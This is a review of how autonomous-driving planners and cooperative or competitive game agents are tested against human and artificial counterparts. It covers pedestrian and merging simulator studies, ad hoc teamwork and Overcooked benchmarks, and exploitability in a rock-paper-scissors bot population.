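The pedestrians in the first row may have been responding mostly to the car's distance rather than its braking. A car at 30 mph covers 72 m in 5.4 seconds, so braking at that distance was possible only at the longer gaps, when many pedestrians would have crossed anyway. Braking still predicted crossing in a model that accounted for the gap, but it was very slight, averaging 0.18 m/s².

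Drivers also moved sideways within the lane, on average 0.24 m away from the pedestrian when the driver went first and 0.15 m when the pedestrian went first. A programmed car that keeps to the centre of its lane omits this cue.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the driver's behaviour matters more than the zebra markings, because the effect of the markings was no longer significant once the model included braking. This conclusion seems too strong. The model also lets the effect of the markings vary with the gap, so the non-significant coefficient describes their effect when the car is zero seconds away. At 3 seconds, the same estimates make the odds of crossing about ten times as high with a zebra crossing as without one. Who influenced whom is also hard to determine. The researchers acknowledge that some drivers may have braked because of something the pedestrian did, such as stepping forward.

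The main result for test design is that pedestrians adjust to how a car approaches. A planner that brakes late and gently could leave a pedestrian waiting even if its plan is to stop. A simulated pedestrian that responds only to the gap would not reveal this problem.

### Comparison with real streets

People in a simulator may behave differently because they know they cannot be hurt. To check this, Kalantari, Lin and colleagues recorded traffic for a week at each of two marked crossings in Leeds for *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* (2025). One was an ordinary zebra crossing, and the other was staggered, with a refuge in the middle of the road, like the one in the simulator. Software picked out 813 possible encounters between a car and a pedestrian, and the researchers kept 562 after watching the videos.

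The share of pedestrians who went first rose with the gap in much the same way in both settings. The correlation between the simulator and the staggered crossing was 0.938, but it is based on only five pairs of numbers, one for each gap, and two rising curves usually correlate strongly. The mostly small differences between the shares are more convincing evidence. The exception was the 5-second gap, where clearly fewer pedestrians went first on the street. The researchers attribute this to sensor errors or some unmeasured factor.

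Other measurements differed between the simulator and the street. Drivers who gave way lost 4.49 seconds on average in the simulator and 2.56 seconds on the street. The instruction to hurry may have made both sides more stubborn, and braking in a simulator may differ from braking in a real car. Pedestrians also walked more slowly in the simulator, despite being told to hurry, perhaps because they felt less at risk. So the simulator seems to be a fair guide to what makes people more or less likely to go first, but not to how long an encounter delays them.

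In the street recordings, pedestrians who walked up to the crossing faster caused drivers less delay. The simulator left out this effect because the bus stop hid the pedestrian until the last step, so neither party could respond to the other's approach. The comparison also covers only marked crossings, so the simulator's results for unmarked places, where the law gives less guidance, remain unchecked.

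### Two drivers and one lane

Experiments on merging used to be one-sided, like those with pedestrians. Stoll and colleagues showed participants videos of another car and asked how they would react, and Shimojo and colleagues programmed one of the two cars. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink had a different person control each car.

Nine pairs of drivers took part. Each pair sat in the same room, separated by a screen and listening to music through headphones, and each driver saw both cars from above on a monitor. The cars passed through a 50 m tunnel, in which the drivers could watch but not act, and then had 50 m to settle who would go first before the lanes joined. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither had the right of way. The researchers asked them to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash. The steering wheel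 vibrated if they strayed from that speed, and they had to wait 20 seconds after a collision.

All 11 starting conditions would have led to a collision if nobody reacted. They differed in the cars' speeds and in the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. Each pair went through every condition ten times, and only 28 of the 990 total merges ended in a collision.

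When neither driver had an advantage, each went first about half the time. In five of the ten unequal conditions, the same side went first in every collision-free merge, regardless of who was driving. In a sixth, the same side went first in all but one. Drivers were more likely to go first when they had a larger projected headway and less likely when they had a higher speed, mainly because the faster car usually started from further back. In the fitted model, a driver who was 0.8 m/s faster needed a projected headway of about 2.4 m to have an even chance of going first.

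Siebinga and colleagues use this result to question studies that label drivers "courteous" or "rude" according to whether they let someone in. In recorded traffic, the courteous driver may just have been further back. As in Leeds, starting positions explained more than character did. But except for the neutral condition, the researchers deliberately left out the conditions in which they expected the advantage to pass from one driver to the other. Individual differences would have mattered most in those conditions, so the experiment probably understates their effect.

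The drivers' pedal movements are useful to anyone programming a counterpart. Drivers picked an acceleration, held it, and changed it abruptly when something prompted a new decision, rather than adjusting continuously. In most merges, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they left the tunnel, so they had apparently reached compatible views of who would go first just by watching. IDM cars don't hold an acceleration in this way or reach such an early agreement. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (2023) attempts to improve on IDM by fitting a four-part model (a plan, communication, a belief about the other driver and a perception of risk) to the same recordings.

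How human a program's driving seems may also depend on who is judging. Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, linked two driving simulators and had either a person or one of three programs cut in ahead of a human driver. Of 92 people who watched videos of the cut-ins, 69% took the human for a human, and 74% took the best program for one. Among participants who drove the other car, the figures were 75% and 62.5%. A simple rule-based program fooled 35% of the viewers but only 12.5% of the drivers. The drivers' percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight drivers, and the researchers call for a larger sample. If the pattern holds, judges who only watch, like those who rated *ReactDrive*'s traffic, may miss flaws that a person in the encounter would notice.

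### Learning that the car always stops

In all of these experiments, researchers tested how people respond to a car they have just met, but automated cars will meet the same people for years. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball explored a possible consequence by treating the street as a game of chicken, in which each party wants to go first but both dread a collision. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers where they have no priority, because a driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. Automated cars don't pose these risks, and their makers will program them to be cautious, so pedestrians who know this can step out with impunity.

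The reasoning fits into one inequality. Let *b* be what a pedestrian gains by going first, *L* the loss from being hit, and *q* the probability that the car does not stop. Stepping out pays if

b > q(b + L)

If being hit is a million times worse than a short wait, stepping out is worth it only when *q* is below about one in a million. With human drivers, *q* is far higher. If *q* is practically zero for an automated car, the pedestrian should always go first, however long the queue behind the car becomes. Millard-Ball expected this to favour neighbourhoods designed for walking and to slow automated cars in cities, which might put people off using them.

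Nobody could learn from personal experience that *q* is so small, because forty encounters in a laboratory, or a thousand on the way to work, would not distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from one in ten thousand. Pedestrians would have to rely on the cars' reputation or take risks that the inequality does not justify. Both are plausible, but they develop over months and among many people, so a participant who spends an hour with a programmed car cannot show either.

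The argument also assumes that pedestrians play the game well, and the Leeds pairs did not play it as standard game theory prescribes. In *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, the thesis behind these experiments, Kalantari (2023) tested two models based on Nash equilibrium, in which neither party could do better by changing its strategy alone. He compared them with two models in which each person gradually builds up a preference while guessing what the other will do. One of these preference models predicted the outcomes best. This counts against equilibrium with the two sets of payoffs he tried, though other payoffs might fit better. It still suggests that incentives alone are not enough to calculate how far people would exploit a yielding car.

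The laboratory evidence on exploitation is thin and mixed. Among the studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, Velasco and colleagues found that people intended to cross as often in front of an automated vehicle as in front of an ordinary one, while Ackermans and colleagues found that conspicuous sensors on the car made people who distrusted automated cars more willing to cross. Deb and colleagues used a car that stopped every time, and warned that participants might come to expect this and step straight into the road.

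In an analysis that controlled for the driver's behaviour, the Leeds pedestrians became more likely to cross at gaps of 3 and 4 seconds over their four rounds of encounters. Without that control there was no trend. Yang and colleagues think the pedestrians had learned to trust that the driver would not hit them. The drivers did not brake any harder as the session went on, but they steered slightly further away from the pedestrian, which the researchers interpret as a growing unwillingness to yield. A car with a fixed program would not have adapted to the pedestrians in this way.

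Yang and colleagues cite reports from real roads of stand-offs at junctions without signals and a rise in crashes in which human drivers rear-end automated cars. These reports suggest that people have trouble predicting the cars, whereas exploiting them would require predicting them well. People could be confused by the cars at first and exploit them once they are familiar.

Robotaxi services make it possible to test whether pedestrians change their behaviour as they learn how the cars behave. One could compare how often pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossing, with the same gap and speed, and check whether the difference grows with each month of service. The speeds must match because a robotaxi that approaches more slowly would change people's decisions even if nobody had learned anything. In the laboratory, the same participants would have to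 return over several weeks. Half could meet a car that always yields, and the other half a car that yields as often as the Leeds drivers did. Both groups would then face the same approaching car.

### The cost of human counterparts

Linked experiments are expensive, so they are small. The Leeds experiment used 32 pairs and needed two large simulators, and both members of each pair had to attend at the same time. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that driving studies often need hundreds of participants, but any one place may have only a few from the group of interest, such as teenagers with attention deficit disorder. The Leeds pedestrians were all aged between 19 and 34.

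These samples are too small to establish safety. Even if the 1,279 encounters had been independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 430, and a car that hit pedestrians that often would be dangerous. The encounters were not independent, because the same two people met 40 times and could learn each other's habits. The merging drivers met 110 times. Siebinga and colleagues suggest changing partners at random, which would reduce this problem but require more people in the laboratory at once.

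Human counterparts also behave differently from one encounter to the next, so a new version of a planner may do better than the old one only because the person it met was more generous. Researchers can repeat the starting positions but not the person's behavior, so they need many encounters to detect a difference that a simulation with fixed random numbers would show in a few runs.

Virtual reality adds its own distortions. Tran and colleagues cite studies in which participants took more risks, overestimated vehicle speeds and accepted shorter gaps than they would on a street. Nearly all of the 31 studies had one pedestrian deal with one vehicle at a time, and none had several pedestrians deal with the same vehicle. A car that always yields may wait a long time if one person steps out and the rest follow, which these experiments could not have shown.

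*CARLAverse* (Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten, 2026) describes an open-source platform that connects car, bicycle and pedestrian simulators, including simulators at different institutions. A central server runs the shared traffic, but each participant's own computer calculates the forces on the steering wheel or pedals, so network delays do not affect how the controls feel. This could make recruitment easier, since participants no longer have to be in one city. The paper presents the design and leaves detailed performance measurements to other publications.

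*CARLAverse* is designed for encounters between human road users. In *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026), a person drives one car with an ordinary gaming wheel and pedals, and the motion planner under test controls the other. The planner receives the person's current position and a short forecast that assumes constant speed and steering angle. A planner that relied on this forecast alone would never account for the person making room for it, so a poor result in a merge could be due to the forecast.

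The program also saves each drive as a repeatable scenario that other researchers can use to test their own planners. A human who deliberately cuts in can supply situations that are rare in ordinary recordings. But the saved scenario only replays the human's driving, so the human can't respond to the planner being tested.

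## Teammates in cooperative games

Teammates share a goal, whereas drivers and pedestrians often compete for the same space. An agent therefore has nothing to gain by forcing a teammate to give way, but a team can still fail if two cooks both fetch onions and nobody fetches a plate. People are expensive and inconsistent test partners, so researchers mostly test cooperative agents with artificial teammates and only sometimes check the results with people.

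Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it by three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to train or agree on roles with its teammates, it cannot change how they are programmed, and everyone shares an objective. The agent may still influence its teammates, but only through how their own rules respond to its actions.

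### Swapping one player into many teams

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) proposed a way to compare two agents as teammates. The tester assembles a pool of other agents, each of which can reach a minimum score in at least one team from the pool. In each round, the tester draws a task and a team that can reach that score, removes one member at random, and lets each candidate in turn take the empty place. The candidate with the higher total team score after many rounds is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and that kind of task.

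Both candidates face the same tasks with the same teammates, so neither gains from drawing a stronger team. They may know what the pool contains, but not which teammates they will get in a given round. In robot football, for instance, a good candidate would notice that its team has no goalkeeper and play in goal, or go for the ball more often if its teammates are weak.

The result also depends on how varied the pool of teammates is. According to Mirsky and colleagues, researchers have filled pools with hand-written programs, trained agents, and programs that students wrote for an assignment.

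Stone and colleagues note that if a teammate plays a fixed strategy, the agent should learn that strategy and play the best response to it. A pool of such teammates can be used to test how quickly an agent recognizes its teammates and how well it fits in with them, but not whether it can teach or lead them. Nothing the agent does changes their later moves, so any effort it spends on teaching only lowers its score.

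They illustrate teaching with a game in which two players take turns pulling one of three levers. Only the teacher knows each lever's average reward, and only the teacher can pull the best lever. The learner tries each of the other two once, then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far, counting both players' pulls.

Suppose the best lever gives 6 points, the second gives 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the third always gives 3. If the learner gets 0 on its first try of the second lever, it will keep pulling the third. The teacher can help by pulling the second lever once instead of the best one, giving up 1 point on average. Half the time the second lever gives 10, which raises the learner's observed average for it to 5, so the learner switches. It then earns 2 more points per pull, on average, for as long as it stays with that lever. The expected gain equals the teacher's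 loss if the learner has one pull left and exceeds it if the learner has more. If the learner were replaying a recorded series of pulls, the teacher would give up the same point on average without changing what the learner does.

### Leading a teammate to a better outcome

An agent can also lead a teammate who never learns anything about the task. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) uses the following game. The agent picks a row, the teammate picks a column, and the number in that cell is the team's score.

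| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The agent and its teammate have been playing row 1 and column 1, for 25 points a round. They could get 40 if both changed, but if only one does, the team immediately scores less. The teammate may not know the scores, or may not trust the agent to play its part.

The teammate expects the agent to repeat its last move and plays the best response to that move. If the agent last played row 1, the teammate plays column 1, and likewise for rows 2 and 3. The table below compares three plans for the next three rounds, first with this teammate and then with one that always plays column 1.

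| Agent's plan | Best-responding teammate | Teammate fixed on column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in row 1 | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 |
| Jump to row 3 | 0 + 40 + 40 = 80 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Play row 2, then row 3 | 10 + 33 + 40 = 83 | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 |

The detour through row 2 is best because it avoids the round with no points. With the fixed teammate, the two plans that lead score almost nothing, and the plan that previously ranked last ranks first. A developer who tests only with fixed teammates will therefore select an agent that never leads.

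A two-round test also penalizes leading, even when the teammate can be led, because staying has earned 50 points by then, jumping 40 and the detour 43. From the third round on, both leading plans earn 15 points more per round than staying. If the teammate instead responds to the mix of the agent's last three moves, jumping to row 3 earns nothing for two rounds and overtakes staying only in the sixth.

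Stone and colleagues prove that if a teammate remembers one move, the best route to the top score never needs more steps than the number of moves available to the player with fewer options. If a route returned to the same row or column, the agent could skip the steps in between. The time their method takes to find the best route grows exponentially with the length of the teammate's memory.

*Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that an agent with several teammates may also be unable to lead them to the best joint action. The most it can do then is lead them into the best cycle of actions within reach. A fair test should therefore compare the agent's score to the best achievable with those teammates.

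### Private conventions

In these examples, the agent knows its teammate's rule. Usually it has to work out the teammate's habits, which may be arbitrary. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints. Two programs that train together might learn to use a hint about colour to mean "play your newest card", while another pair gives the same hint a different meaning. Each pair scores well on its own, but a player from one pair will misread hints from a player in the other.

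A program that trains by self-play can develop such a private code without anyone noticing. The self-play driving policy had a similar problem: it handled its own copies well but collided with other cars. Researchers therefore test with partners from other training runs or methods, which is called zero-shot coordination. But a pool of a hundred Hanabi partners may use only a few conventions if the training method tends to produce the same ones.

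### Scripted partners in a kitchen

Much of the recent work uses Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it. Both earn 20 points for each soup served. Some kitchens are so narrow that the cooks get in each other's way, and in others neither can make a soup alone.

Knott and colleagues first tried testing agents with human partners in this game, but people's behaviour varied so much that useful results would have needed a very large sample. In 2021 the team instead wrote ten types of test, modelled on the unit tests programmers use to check how software handles unusual inputs.

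Five of these are about unusual states of the kitchen, such as a counter full of objects. The rest are about the partner. In one, the partner insists on delivering a soup, and the agent has to get out of the way. In two others, the partner either stands still, as if away from the keyboard, or acts at random, and the agent has to take over its work.

A scripted partner is the right choice here because the correct action is unambiguous. An agent that blocks someone carrying a soup should move, whatever that person does next. A motionless script accurately models a person who has left the keyboard, because that person does not respond to anything. Knott and colleagues kept only situations in which the right behaviour would be obvious to a human. They point out that if the partner is holding nothing, fetching an onion and fetching a dish can both be sensible, depending on what the partner prefers.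 A test with a scripted partner would then penalize one of two reasonable choices.

They also rejected searching for the partner that causes the most trouble, because such a partner could stand at the serving point and prevent any agent from scoring.

No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-written planner passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchens and 95% of the tests that had unusual partners but required no memory. It also passed 75% of the tests with motionless and random partners. Those tests were supposed to require memory, but the planner had almost none, so an agent can apparently pass many of them without working out what kind of partner it has.

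For comparison, Knott and colleagues measured each agent's average reward with 20 artificial partners. Half imitated human players, and half followed a hand-designed model of human reasoning. Starting training games from positions in games between people raised test scores in nearly every category, but average reward stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at average reward would have abandoned this improvement.

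The two measures also disagreed in the opposite direction. Agents trained with a mixture of both kinds of partner earned a much higher average reward than agents trained only with imitators, but did about equally well on the tests. The researchers think this is because the 20 partners used to measure the reward were the same kind of mixture. Average reward therefore partly reflects how closely the test partners resemble the training partners.

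These figures are for agents from 2021. The test suite covers only the failures its designers thought of, and it does not test whether an agent can lead a partner who would follow.

### Measuring against the best response

An average score also depends on how good the partners are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, correct for this by dividing the agent's return by the best return anyone could get with the same partner. In the notation used for the crossing, the measure for a partner σ is

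J(π, σ) / J(BR(σ), σ)

where BR(σ) is the best response to σ. In practice, this is an agent trained specifically with that partner. Suppose an agent earns 60 points with a weak partner and 100 with a strong one, and the best responses earn 80 and 200. The agent has achieved 75% of what was possible with the weak partner and only 50% with the strong one. To combine the ratios for many partners, the researchers average the middle half, so a few extreme partners cannot dominate the result.

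In the leading example, an agent that stays in row 1 scores a perfect 1.0 on this measure with the fixed teammate. With the best-responding teammate, it scores 75/83, or about 0.90, over three rounds, and its score approaches 25/40, or about 0.63, in a long game. The measure can therefore detect a failure to lead, but only if the pool contains partners who can be led. In the formal model behind *ZSC-Eval*, partners choose their actions based only on the current state of the game. They can respond to where the agent stands or what it leaves on a counter, but they don't remember what it did earlier.

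To create varied partners, Wang and colleagues trained each with the normal game reward plus a bonus or penalty for particular events. Keeping the game reward discourages partners from sabotaging the team. Partners who behave differently can still have the same best response, so from these candidates they selected a set for which the best responses to each partner differ as much as possible. They also added half-trained versions of the selected partners, which score about half as much.

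Agents from all the training methods tended to do worse, relative to the best response, with expert partners than with moderate ones. Raw scores can hide this because a good partner raises the team's total. Training with larger populations also helped less when the partner was an expert. Wang and colleagues suggest that current methods don't produce enough different kinds of skilled training partners.

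They then checked whether tests with artificial partners rank training methods in the same order as tests with people. The next table gives the ranks of plain self-play and of four methods that train with a population of partners (HSP, MEP, FCP and COLE). The last column gives the rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
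|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Imitations of people | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

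Self-play ranks last with every kind of partner, which raises every correlation with the human ranking except the perfect one. When self-play is excluded from the ranking, the correlation for self-play partners on Counter Circuit falls from 0.10 to −0.8. Of the remaining four methods, COLE ranks first and HSP last with self-play partners, while HSP ranks first and COLE last with people, so a developer who relied on self-play partners would have chosen the wrong method.

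ZSC-Eval's partners do better, at 0.8 and 1.0 when self-play is excluded. But this comparison covers only a handful of methods in two kitchens, and in one of them the simpler imitations of people gave exactly the same ranking. The choice of kitchen also matters. In two commonly used ones, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, all the methods, including self-play, did about equally well, so even a good pool of partners could not have separated them.

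### Partners who can follow

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares cooperating with a teammate to choosing a language. Two people who share several languages may try more than one before settling on the one that suits them both. But agents usually train with partners that each "speak" only one language, so they learn to follow whatever their partner does and never find out that some partners could switch to something better.

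One of their test games is a rendezvous, in which two players move around a plane and earn a reward by meeting at one of several landmarks. Some test partners stick to one convention, while others have learned to go along with several, but not all. The researchers call the second kind "adaptive", but strictly they are reactive counterparts, since their rule stays fixed.

ConventionPlay trains its agent with both types of partner. The table compares it with three other methods. Each figure is the percentage of the best possible return that a method achieved with a given partner, averaged over three training runs.

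| Training method | Unequal landmarks, fixed partners | Unequal landmarks, responsive partners | Equal landmarks, responsive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to fixed partners | 92.6 | 78.5 | 99.0 |
| FCP | 94.4 | 74.2 | 98.1 |
| SyKLRBR | 94.3 | 81.1 | 98.9 |
| ConventionPlay | 96.1 | 88.8 | 98.8 |

With fixed partners, the four methods score within four points of each other, which is less than the variation between training runs for the best-response agent. With responsive partners and landmarks of unequal value, ConventionPlay is ahead by 8 to 15 points. The difference disappears when all landmarks are worth the same, because there is no better landmark to lead a partner to. A test of leadership therefore needs partners who can follow and a choice between better and worse outcomes.

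The agent's paths in the rendezvous game show that it first looks for a better landmark than the one its partner chose. If the partner shows no sign of adapting, the agent gives up and joins the partner. If the partner does respond, the agent keeps heading for the most valuable landmark, then tries the second most valuable.

The evidence is weaker in the team's other game, in which both players have to pick the same action repeatedly. When the actions had unequal values, ConventionPlay led by 12 points with fixed partners and 10 with responsive ones, so testing with responsive partners revealed nothing new. Sriraman and colleagues also made the responsive test partners in much the same way as the ones ConventionPlay trained with. This resemblance may account for some of its lead in both games, as with the mixed population in Knott and colleagues' experiment.

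Leading can also cause problems. In the matching game with unequal values, two ConventionPlay agents playing together reached only 60%, compared with 92% for two SyKLRBR agents. Perhaps each ConventionPlay agent was trying to lead the other.

### When agents learn what their partners can do

To lead a partner well, an agent needs some idea of what that partner can do. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, investigated when agents learn this without being explicitly trained to. They used a version of Overcooked in which partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent had a memory and an extra action that let it choose which of these two tasks its partner should do.

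After training, the researchers checked whether a simple classifier could read a partner's speeds from the agent's internal state. The classifier's accuracy rose during each game as the agent saw more of its partner, and it was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign those partners' tasks. Agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not influence them encoded much less about their partners' speeds, less even than agents that had trained with only one partner.

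In a test, then, an agent may do badly with partners who can be led because its training gave it no reason to tell partners apart. Adding partners to the training pool may not help if the agent cannot use what it learns about them. But the agents in this experiment could assign tasks, which an ad hoc teammate cannot do, so the result may not carry over to an agent that has to influence its partner through its own actions.

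Agents can also sometimes adapt to partners without influencing them. In a separate experiment, agents could not see their partners, who always did the same task but with varying competence. Agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner. The score alone doesn't show how much the agents trained with varied partners knew about them, but they coped better with differences in competence.

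Halfway through a game, Mon-Williams and colleagues also replaced the partner with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped and then recovered as the agent reassigned the tasks. This is a useful test because an agent that has merely settled into a good routine will not recover.

### Trials with people

Two recent human trials let us check whether the agent that does best with artificial partners also does best with people. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that sorts the behaviour of artificial partners into clusters and learns how to cooperate with each. During a game, it predicts the partner's next action from each cluster and gives more weight to the clusters that predict well. After every step, it spreads part of the weight evenly over all clusters so that it can quickly switch to favouring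 a different one. When the researchers switched partners halfway through a game, a version without this spreading failed to detect the change and scored lower in the second half.

The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee for this method, but it covers only how well the agent predicts the partner's actual moves. It therefore has the same gap that Arora and colleagues found in the standard definition of regret.

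The researchers first tested TALENTS with 12 artificial partners it had not trained with. They compared it with GAMMA, which uses a generative model to create additional training partners, and with a plain best response to the training population. The table gives the average scores when all three trained with the population later used for the human trial.

| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
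|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |
| GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 | 388 |
| Plain best response | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

TALENTS scored highest everywhere except in Forced Coordination, where the plain best response did, as it also did when trained with two other populations. In Ring, the plain best response scored almost as high as TALENTS, but only 289 and 336 when trained with the other two populations. The training population in the table was produced the same way as the test partners, so this may be another case in which similarity between training and test partners raised the score.

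In the human trial, 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with each agent, in one of the first three kitchens. Judging from the reported statistics, about 86 remained in the score comparison after the researchers removed inactive players. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. Participants also trusted TALENTS more than the plain best response and found the teamwork more fluent.

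So the overall winner was the same with people as with artificial partners. But the paper doesn't give the human scores for each kitchen, so readers can't tell whether the reversal in Forced Coordination also happened with people. If scores there were about as low with people as with artificial partners, that kitchen would hardly have affected the overall average, and TALENTS could have won the trial while losing there. Dividing each score by the best response's score, as in *ZSC-Eval*, would have given the three kitchens more equal weight.

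In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent, CECP, trains with a population of partners in thousands of generated kitchens and also learns to predict the next state of the game. In the trial, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP had the highest average score, although it had never trained in these two kitchens and four of its five competitors had.

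CECP had also come first in two tests with artificial partners. In one, the partners were imitations of people, each trained on only three to five recorded games. The other was cross-play, in which an agent plays with agents from other training runs of its own method. Each method therefore has a different pool of partners, and it can do well simply because its runs produce similar agents. The human trial is a fairer comparison because the partners for all six methods came from the same group of people.

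The paper gives the full results only as charts, so the agreement is clear for first place but harder to judge for the other five places. Agreement on first place may be enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best agent. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, tests with self-play partners also ranked the right agent first in one kitchen, Coordination Ring, and the wrong one first in the other.

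Zhang and colleagues could also read a partner's level of training from CECP's internal state, though CECP could not assign tasks. Learning to predict the next state of the game may have helped, because that state depends partly on what the partner does. The agent also acted on this information. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the other pot to its partner, while with a less trained one, it made sure at least one soup got started. Its estimates of human players' skill loosely matched the experience those players reported.

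Participants rated CECP highest for adapting to them, but people adapt too, and a team's score does not show who adapted. Erasing the agent's memory of the game halfway through, without telling the participant, could help separate the two. If the score dropped and then recovered, the agent had probably been using what it had learned about its partner. If the score stayed the same, the person had probably done most of the adapting.

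## A fixed population of opponents

A teammate who notices an agent's weakness will try to work around it, but an opponent will exploit it. A test against opponents should therefore measure both how well the agent does on average and how badly it could lose to an opponent who set out to beat it. Researchers have compared these two measurements most closely in rock-paper-scissors, a game so simple that all of the difficulty comes from the opponents.

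### Forty-three programs

Around 2000, Darse Billings ran two contests for programs that play rock-paper-scissors. A match lasts 1,000 throws. The winner of each throw scores 1 point and the loser scores −1, while a tie scores 0. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) turned 43 of these programs into a test population, made up of 25 contest entries and 18 mostly simple programs, some of them deliberately weak.

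Several of the simple programs ignore the opponent. Rockbot always plays rock, Pibot plays a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi, and Randbot chooses at random. Others try to predict the opponent's next throw. Freqbot2 plays whatever beats the opponent's most frequent throw so far, which wins nearly every throw against Rockbot but makes Freqbot2 easy to predict.

Iocainebot, which won the first contest, accounts for this. If it predicts rock, it can play paper. But an opponent that predicts the paper will play scissors, so rock may be better, and an opponent that predicts the rock will play paper, so scissors may be better still. Iocainebot makes several predictions, derives six strategies from each by this kind of reasoning, and plays the strategy that would have earned the most so far in the match. Greenberg, which won the second contest, adds more prediction methods. Both programs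 store every throw of the current match, but they have no information about who the opponent is and carry nothing over to the next match.

### Return and exploitability

J(π, σ) is again the score that π can expect against σ, here in points per match. Let P be the population, with N members. The population return is the average over all members:

R(π) = (1/N) Σ J(π, σ), summed over σ in P

Exploitability is what the agent would lose to the opponent best suited to beating it. One player's gain is the other's loss, so

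E(π) = max [−J(π, σ)], over all possible σ

This maximum is never below zero, because an opponent that plays at random breaks even. Searching all possible opponents usually takes too much computation, so Lanctot and colleagues mostly use within-population exploitability, E_P(π), which is the same maximum taken over only the members of P. Their combined score is R(π) − E_P(π). The table gives these figures for eight of the programs.

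| Program | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Combined score | Rank out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 | 1 |
| Iocainebot | 255.00 | 5.01 | 250.00 | 2 |
| Biopic | 196.37 | 36.67 | 159.70 | 3 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 | 7 |
| Randbot | 0.23 | 1.20 | −0.96 | 17 |
| Pibot | 4.52 | 81.00 | −76.48 | 18 |
| Russrocker4 | 172.33 | 529.75 | −357.42 | 29 |
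| Rockbot | −610.12 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.12 | 42 |

Phasenbott ranks third on return alone but seventh on the combined score, because one member of the population beats it by 111.71 points a match. Russrocker4 is a more extreme case, winning by 172 points on average but losing to one opponent by 530. A program can have a high average return despite such a defeat because it can win up to 1,000 points from each of the weakest members.

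Randbot would rank first on exploitability alone. Random play wins, loses and ties a third of its throws each on average, so no opponent can expect to do better than break even. The 1.20 in the table is presumably sampling noise, since it is the largest of 43 estimates. But Randbot also only breaks even against Rockbot, which is easy to beat because it always plays rock. To do better, a program has to respond to patterns in its opponent's play, and its responses may form a pattern that the opponent can exploit. Greenberg is remarkable because it wins by 288 points on average and is still very hard to exploit.

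The combined score gives both measures equal weight, but other weights are possible. If exploitability counted a quarter as much, Phasenbott would be third again. If it counted double, Phasenbott would be only 11 points ahead of Randbot. Greenberg and Iocainebot would keep the top two places in both cases.

### What the population fails to find

The members of P were not designed to find one another's weaknesses, so E_P is only a lower bound on E. To see how far it falls short, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs against each of the 43 members of P in turn. The eight used two learning methods and remembered between one and ten throws. On average, the best of the eight beat its target by 420.3 points, while the best member of P beat it by 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most targets, this percentage was between 50% and 100%.

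The error can be large for a single bot such as Pibot, which takes its throws from the digits of pi and repeats them in every match. An opponent programmed with the sequence would win all 1,000 throws, but the most successful member of the population wins by only 81. No member detects the sequence, so Pibot ranks just behind random play on the combined score.

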